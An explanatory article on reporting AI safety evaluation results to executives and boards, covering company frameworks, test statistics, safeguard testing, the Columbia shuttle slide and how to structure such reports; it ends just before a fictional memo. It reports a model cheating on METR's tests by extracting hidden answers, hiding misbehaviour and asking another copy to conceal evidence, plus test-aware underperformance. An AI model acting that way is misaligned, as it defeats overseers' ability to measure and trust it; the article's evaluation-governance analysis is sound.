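# Reporting AI safety evaluation results to executives and boards

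## Who decides about a new AI model, and what are they told?

Reporting AI safety evaluation results to executives and boards is the step between testing an AI model and deciding what to do with it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before such a company releases a model, and sometimes while it is still training one, its staff run safety evaluations, which are tests used to judge risk. They cover what the model can do, what it tends to do and what people can make it do. For example, testers check whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, is skilled at breaking into computer systems or tends to get round human control. The testers write up what they found, senior colleagues turn it into advice, an executive decides what to do, and directors on the company's board oversee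 the executive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for testing and guarding its strongest models, covers severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of these harms have never happened, as OpenAI notes, so the people deciding about a model have to rely on test results and arguments instead of a record of past accidents.

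### The basic terms

Evaluating an AI model for dangerous capabilities is like checking whether a small child can get into the medicine cabinet. The evaluation consists of putting the child in front of the cabinet and watching. Beforehand, the parent decides to install a lock if the child can open the door without help. An AI company would call this a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that requires stronger safeguards. A bored child may wander off without showing what they can do, so a careful parent leaves a stool nearby and puts sweets on the shelf. This effort to bring out the most the child can do is called elicitation. The lock and childproof caps are safeguards. The residual risk is the chance that the child still gets at the pills, for example because a guest forgot the lock.

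OpenAI has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Models at High need adequate safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

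To elicit a model's full abilities, OpenAI has its testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone outside the company may later find a better method. Anthropic (2026) records in the public log of changes to its safety policy that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The company disclosed the gap in its internal report and thought it unlikely that the tests had badly understated the model's abilities. A leader told only that the model was "below the threshold" would not have known to ask about the gap.

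AI safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and limiting who gets access. Some safeguards protect against malicious users, and others against a model that causes harm on its own. OpenAI's staff have to argue for each kind separately.

### How a finding travels at OpenAI

The written record starts with automated tests. For each test, staff set in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results, and anything that should change how a reader interprets them, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company.

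The group can conclude that the model did or did not cross the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies, consultations with outside experts, or specialists testing the model by hand for weaknesses. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgement based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

When a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. In it they list the ways this release could cause severe harm, match each to the safeguards meant to prevent it, and give evidence on how well those safeguards work. They also assess the remaining risk and note the limits of their information. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive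 as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable request, but it also slightly encourages the group to propose smaller changes.

The group only advises. The final decision belongs to what the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who decides whether to go ahead and accepts the residual risk. Leadership may reject the group's recommendation or decide without its participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final call within the group. A director reading the group's advice would want to bear in mind that its members are chosen by the person they advise, though this does not show that their advice is too lenient.

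The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Its members can review decisions and require reports from Leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers are strong on paper, but the directors may not learn when they need to use them. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but names no document that the committee routinely receives, neither the Capabilities Report nor a recommendation that the chief executive turned down. OpenAI does undertake to document the reports made to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning, and employees may request a summary. But the directors have to know to ask for this record, and they have to ask the people whose decisions they oversee.

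OpenAI has added a second layer to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For Europe, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks. Material changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

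### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI used this process for its model Astra in the summer of 2026. The company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations, and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation.

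In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it was preparing a new version. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company said that the original framework, largely written in December 2023, no longer suited models that can hack autonomously. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened safeguards. Yet it made the September designation, its most serious threshold decision until then, under the existing framework. No revised version appears to have come out since, and OpenAI described the safeguards for a Critical model in the Astra announcement itself.

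Decisions about new models are moving earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to safety cases, a term from aviation and nuclear power for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Chief executives who once decided only whether to release a model now face several decisions, the earliest of which come when testers know least about the model.

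Some relevant evidence comes from outside planned tests. In September, OpenAI set up a channel for researchers to report unintended model behavior. Those reports go to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team to work out whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling the technology news site The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The site updated its article to include the denial (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company gave the same statement to a second outlet (ETV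 Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*).

The two accounts agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject, with separate leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times, which has not withdrawn its report, placed them inside existing teams. Jain's predecessor had left shortly before. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported the departure in July, when OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president.

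Constantin concludes that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. That matters because the risks interact. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model skilled at hacking and able to act alone for long stretches might get past the company's monitoring and undermine its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity lead and a biology lead could each write an accurate report and both miss this. The arrangement may still work, because one head of safety receives the findings on every subject and the Safety Advisory Group is designed to look across subjects. But people near the top of the chain must now combine the findings, and they have less time for it than a dedicated team would.

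### How a finding travels at Anthropic

The main document under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the Risk Report, in which the company states the overall risk from its models and explains its reasoning. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, rather than with each new model. The latest version of the policy appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, is responsible for the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken its own rules. For a Risk Report, internal specialists assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether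 the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release.

They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects directors of Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI's procedure, this one requires the documents to be sent without a request and includes the objections, so directors can see what the company's own experts found unconvincing. Anthropic also shares the full text with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version leaves out something important.

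But the directors and the Trust normally get all this after the decision. They have to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway.

The Trust gained further powers under version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report to get a second opinion on what management has told it, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust is also entitled to regular briefings on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. These powers do not include a veto over an ordinary release.

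Because Risk Reports come out infrequently, a model may be released between two of them, and the full account of overall risk then follows later. Anthropic partly fills this gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In each Risk Report, it also reviews whether certain past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. In its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rely largely on the company's account of itself.

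### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have also published frameworks, but with less detail on how findings reach directors. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, an internal governance body judges whether the safety case is good enough for release. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the release decision to a leadership team, which can demand more tests or safeguards first. xAI assigns particular risks to staff it calls "risk owners".

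### Why executives and directors need different information

An executive deciding about a particular model, perhaps within the week, needs to know whether it crossed a threshold, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, where the safeguards are weak, and what could still go wrong if the company goes ahead. These details matter because the judgement is often close. When it is, the doubts behind the conclusion need the executive's attention most. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted in the same announcement that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

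Directors are responsible for checking whether the process behind such decisions can be trusted. Giving them the same summary the executive gets does not help much with this, because they would be repeating the executive's judgement with less time and usually less expertise, and would nearly always agree. They need evidence that covers several decisions. For example, six subjective calls in a row in the company's favour would be worth discussing, even though any one of them means little. Directors also need to know how often the chief executive set aside the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and whether testers keep running out of time before launches.

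Anthropic's board already receives some of this information. It gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible policy violations by the company, including reports that turned out to be unfounded. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it directly. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The check excludes "substantive outcomes", so the company could pass even if it made a bad judgement while following every step.

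In the hardest cases, the division of labour no longer holds and directors decide about a particular model. This happens when OpenAI's board considers reversing a decision, or when Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves. The directors then need everything the executive had, early enough to act on it. At both companies, most of that material comes from the management whose decision is in question. The clearest exception in either company's rules is the outside review that Anthropic's Trust can request, because the Trust has approved the reviewers and management does not write their conclusions.

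## What can a safety team claim from a test result?

Much of what an executive or director reads about a new model began as a score, such as three successes in ten attempts. To turn that score into a risk judgement, which is a conclusion about how likely and how bad a harm is, staff make several inferences, any of which can be wrong.

### From a score to a risk judgement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a practice computer network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

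Staff have to answer several questions before they can turn "3 of 10" into a statement about risk. Are ten attempts enough to estimate how often the model succeeds? Would it have done better with other instructions or a bigger budget? Did it solve the task by legitimate means? Would it behave the same way outside a test? Does the practice network resemble the networks that criminals attack? Will customers get the version that AISI tested, or one that refuses such requests?

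The practice network was easier than many real targets. It had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. So AISI claimed only that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This is a good template for a claim to a chief executive, because it covers only the kind of network AISI tested.

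### Why a result is a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task this time, with these instructions and tools. A result is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI's rules treat it as one.

A model's test score can be far below what it is capable of. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) describes cybersecurity tests by Meta that other researchers repeated with better elicitation, raising success on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, allowing the model one attempt at each task. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his cases, so they don't show how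 large the gap usually is.

A test result also depends on how much money the team spends on running the model. AISI let each attempt on its practice network use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. The wording of a task can change the score, so *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends wording each task in several ways.

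"Lower bound" describes the model's ability, but an executive might take it to mean that the real danger always exceeds the score. Harm also depends on other things, such as how well the target is defended. Claude Mythos Preview may be better at hacking than AISI's test showed and still do less damage to a well-defended bank than its score on an undefended network suggests.

The lower bound also explains why "we found no evidence that the model can do this" is a much weaker claim than "we have ruled this out". Staff may find no evidence simply because they tested briefly and carelessly. To rule out an ability, they need a test that any model with the ability would pass, enough attempts, and good reason to think they saw the best the model can do.

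A safety team can test for a simpler skill that the harmful act requires. A model that cannot exploit a basic software flaw, even with good elicitation, is unlikely to be able to run a whole hacking campaign. But OpenAI points out that a model that passes this kind of test may still be unable to carry out the harmful act. Once models improve enough to pass, the team can no longer cite the test as evidence of safety, though a pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it could not rule out the possibility.

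### What ten attempts can show

If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The true success rate, *p*, is the share of attempts the model would complete over a very long series. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ruling out success rates above 5% at the same level of confidence would take 59 failures in a row, and ruling out rates above 1% would take 299.

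Low rates matter because attackers can keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten test attempts about 60% of the time. Someone who let the same model try fifty times would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

The usual formula for error bars obscures this problem. It gives a range of the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of attempts). With no successes, the result is zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated test results whose true rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. The "exact" interval is more conservative and often somewhat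 wider than necessary.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Usual formula | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

The exact interval for zero successes ends at 31% here, and not at 26%, because a two-sided interval allows for error at both ends.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this checkpoint took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. This result is not enough to tell the board that the model's success rate has doubled. The exact intervals for the two checkpoints, 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, overlap across most of their length. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real change, so it helps to compare the results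 directly. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 37% of the time.

AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. The board should hear about the results on both networks. It should also hear which checkpoint the company plans to release, because a test of an earlier checkpoint can miss an improvement that came later in training.

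### When the model recognises the test or cheats

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use or, on a test of dangerous skills, perform below its ability. OpenAI's lowest tier of loss-of-control risk already includes models that can recognise a test if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed to. A model may also score well without doing the task it was set.

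In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

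METR then had to decide how to score the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, as it normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and meant METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

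No scoring rule corrects for cheating. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR's position to that of someone whose scale reads 130 pounds when they are barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots, and who should stop trusting the scale. METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

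METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It judged from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI progress, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This seems reasonable, but it depends partly on evidence from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

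If staff at OpenAI had told their chief executive that the model's time horizon was "11.3 hours by the standard method", they would have been accurate but badly misleading. They should say that the measurement failed, why it failed, and which other evidence supports the conclusion about risk. They can then give the three figures to show how much the result depends on the scoring.

The safety team should also report the cheating to the chief executive as a separate finding. METR saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to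 avoid detection. So if the number of incidents falls, an executive should ask whether the monitoring would still catch them.

### A laboratory trial with two possible headlines

Tests of what a model knows about biology can overstate how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. To test this directly, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

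The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). A company could truthfully report this result under the headline "AI did not help beginners build a virus".

But so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly hindered or greatly helped people. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled evidence from all five tasks in another analysis. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A critic could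 cite the same paper to claim that "AI makes beginners 40% more likely to succeed at virus work."

Each headline leaves out the uncertainty. A fairer summary for a board would be something like: "In a trial with mid-2025 models, too few people finished to show whether AI helps beginners complete the whole process. A later analysis suggests a modest benefit on individual tasks and makes a benefit of more than about 2.6-fold unlikely."

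Other results suggest some benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of people without AI. But the pooled analysis deserves less weight than the main one because the researchers chose it after the low completion rates became clear.

The trial's date matters as much as its statistics. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and newer ones became available only towards the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were beginners at using AI too, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. A company that cites this trial as evidence about a model from late 2026 needs to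 argue separately that the result still applies.

### Results before and after safeguards

The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. So the trial was closer to a test of what the models could do than of what the public could get from them. Leaders need to know both, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

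Testing a model without safeguards gives an idea of the harm that could follow if someone got past them or stole the model, while testing it with safeguards measures how well they work. If staff report only that the model refused every dangerous request, the chief executive does not know what would happen when someone gets around the refusals. A report only that the model can help with a weapon leaves out whether restricted access would be safe enough. Bowen and colleagues work through the four combinations of results.

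| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Model refuses reliably | Release is probably safe, even if anyone can download the model |
| No dangerous ability found | Model often complies | Release may be safe, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Model refuses reliably | Restricted access may be safe, if the company can prevent theft and attempts to get round the safeguards |
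| Dangerous ability found | Model often complies | The company needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Both kinds of test still give lower bounds. Testers may not bring out everything an unguarded model can do, and attackers may get past the safeguards in a way the testers never tried.

Models with similar scores on one test can pose different risks. In an experiment on older models, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on a set of chemistry questions, according to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the research by the organisation FAR.AI. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A board that saw only the chemistry scores would have thought the two models equally risky.

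Testing an unguarded model takes extra work because companies often train a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time. An unguarded version, which testers call a "helpful-only" model, may not exist until someone builds one for the test.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely covered both the guarded and unguarded versions of a model, and that outside evaluators mostly tested the guarded one. Practice has since improved in some places. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. A reader can conclude from these two results that safety did not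 depend on the refusals alone.

### Do companies' reports support their conclusions?

In 2025, Stein-Perlman complained mainly that companies published scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that claim. OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners make biological threats but could not yet do so, and did not say what result would have changed this conclusion. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

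The companies may have been right about these models. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that high thresholds are defensible because the tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do well on them without being as useful in practice. The laboratory trial supports this to some extent. But the companies could have made this argument themselves and, with little effort, added a paragraph on what score would change their minds. None of the three appears to have answered the criticism publicly.

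Anthropic has since let outsiders check its reasoning in more detail. In February 2026 it concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with this conclusion but finds that Anthropic's evidence does not establish it. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

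The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked that box, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%". It also thought the wording might push people towards reassuring answers, because a table in the survey covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

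Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It called the published claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

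METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had run its own tests, and because the public had by then used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. An executive deciding whether to release a model does not yet have this record of public use.

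## What should a report to executives or the board contain?

An executive can read a report and miss the most important fact even when staff interpreted the test correctly, as happened at NASA in January 2003.

### The Columbia slide

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage. They relied on Crater, a computer model that predicts how far debris will penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles, and presented the results on slides from Boeing, a NASA contractor.

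The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of these slides, titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The reason, given in the first point below the title, was that Crater had predicted much more damage to the tile coating in earlier tests than the foam caused. A manager could reasonably have concluded that the real damage would be milder than predicted.

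The last two lines undermined that conclusion. They read "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" and "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". The "ramp" was the piece of foam that hit Columbia, which the engineers thought was 640 times larger than the pieces in the tests. Later analysis put the figure at 400. Crater had overestimated the damage from pieces of 3 cubic inches, but that didn't show it would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger.

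The investigators drew on an analysis by Edward Tufte, who studies how people present information. He noted that the slide's title referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage, and suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. The engineers had spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of headings and bullet points. They had used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a barely detectable effect to enough damage to kill everyone on board. The investigators thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that it was about "a life-threatening situation".

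The warning became even weaker as it moved up. The engineers cut their first briefing to fit the schedule, and it took 40 minutes. The Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, got a three-minute version. Columbia broke apart on its return in February, and all seven astronauts died.

Some people thought Tufte blamed the slides too much. A writer for Design Observer (2003) complained that he "again wants to blame bad information design". Annetta Cheek, who coordinated plain-language work at the Federal Aviation Administration, defended PowerPoint in a 2004 magazine article that Tufte reposted in *ET on Columbia Evidence (2003)*. She said that people who just read out their slides are poor speakers and would read out note cards if they had those instead.

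The investigators' other findings partly support these critics. Managers had refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle in orbit, and the leader of the Mission Management Team hurried to conclude that there was no safety problem. A clearer slide might not have changed her mind, but it would have made the mismatch with the test data much harder for her to overlook.

### What the published guides ask for

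Three published guides list what to report about AI tests and risks. They mainly cover public reports and reports to regulators and outside experts, so a safety team writing to its chief executive has to choose which parts to use.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 experts. Most of the criteria cover how a test worked, such as the number of questions, who graded the answers and how testers elicited the model's abilities. The last five cover what the company concluded from the results. A report gets credit only for information it contains, even if the same information is public elsewhere. This rule is also sensible for reports to executives, because they are busy and won't look up another document to find out whether the safeguards were on.

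The Canadian AI Safety Institute has published a shorter list for every kind of evaluator, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all results.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers models that a company uses internally, often before release. It organises the report around an argument for safety. The company examines whether the model, or a malicious employee, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. The company must also present the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion and explain any evidence it leaves out.

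Of the three lists, the STREAM criteria are the best for checking a test, and the internal-use guide is the best for checking an argument. Only the Canadian list makes conflicts of interest a basic item. None of them includes a deadline for the decision or a comparison of the options, because their readers don't have to choose what happens to the model.

A complete report can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company could meet their whole standard with badly flawed tests, as long as it disclosed enough for a reader to find the flaws. Most directors don't have access to their company's internal models, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that people without this access have trouble confirming what a company reports about those models.

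### The parts of a report, in order

The report should open with what the executive has to decide and by when. If it begins "Please decide by 12 March whether to release the model on 16 March", the executive knows what to look for in the rest and how much time is left for more tests. Without a request like this, they may treat the report as background and do nothing.

The recommendation comes next, since the executive will want to know what the people who studied the model would do. It also creates a record that lets the board see later whether the executive overruled the advice.

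The team then gives its main risk judgement in a sentence or two, along with its confidence in that judgement. The report needs both because a team may think harm is unlikely after months of testing or after a single afternoon, and the executive should rely much less on the judgement based on an afternoon's testing.

The one or two results that the judgement depends on come next. An executive who gets fifteen scores can't tell which of them would change the conclusion if it were wrong. In their sample report, McCaslin and colleagues rank a study of beginners above a multiple-choice test as evidence. Stating what kind of argument the evidence supports also helps. Delaney and colleagues point out that arguments based on a model's lack of ability are the most likely to weaken over time, because models improve. Arguments based on monitoring and access limits are strongest when the company regularly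 tries to defeat those controls.

The team should then list what it did not test, and why. Otherwise, as Delaney and colleagues note, the reader can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap. They cite METR, which explained in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act on its own. Sometimes the reason is that someone refused a request. NASA's managers, for example, refused to get images of Columbia, and the engineers then had to prove the danger without them. If a safety team asks for two more weeks of testing and doesn't get them, it should record that in this list.

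The report should then list the options, each with its residual risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive formally accepts that risk, but this acceptance means little if they have seen only one option. The team should also describe the risks of waiting. For example, employees may keep using the model while its release is on hold.

The report should also describe any dissent. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to describe important disagreements and how they handled them, for example by telling senior leaders before the release. In their invented example, three of the eight members of a safety team disagree with the risk rating or the evidence for it, each for a different reason. The leaders keep the rating but bring the next evaluation forward and monitor the model more closely. So dissent can improve a decision without reversing it. If nobody disagreed, the report should say so, because otherwise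 an executive can't tell whether anyone asked.

The last part of the report should say what would change its advice. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to name the results that would have led them to a different conclusion, which OpenAI did not do for o3, and to say whether they decided on those results before testing. They also ask for a forecast of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months. An executive can turn these answers into instructions, such as "restrict access if outside testers get past the safeguards".

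Everything else can go in an appendix. A detail belongs in the main report if a different answer could change the decision.

| In the main report | In the appendix |
|---|---|
| The results that the judgement depends on | All other scores, with intervals and numbers of runs |
| Whether the safeguards were on | The exact model version and a description of each safeguard |
| Time spent on elicitation | Prompts, software tools and computing limits |
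| How the model compares with people or earlier models | How the testers recruited and paid the people |
| Disagreements about the risk | How often graders disagreed about answers |
| How long the team had to study the results | Grading instructions and sample questions |

A detail that usually belongs in the appendix sometimes belongs in the main report. For example, executives don't usually need to know how often graders disagreed, but they do need to know if graders disagreed about the one answer that would have put the model over the threshold.

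### A weak memo and a strong one

The two memos below are fictional, including all names, dates and figures. Both are based on the same test of a model called Larch. The testers switched off the safeguards, spent two days on elicitation and ran Larch 40 times against a practice computer network, which it never took over.

The weak memo:

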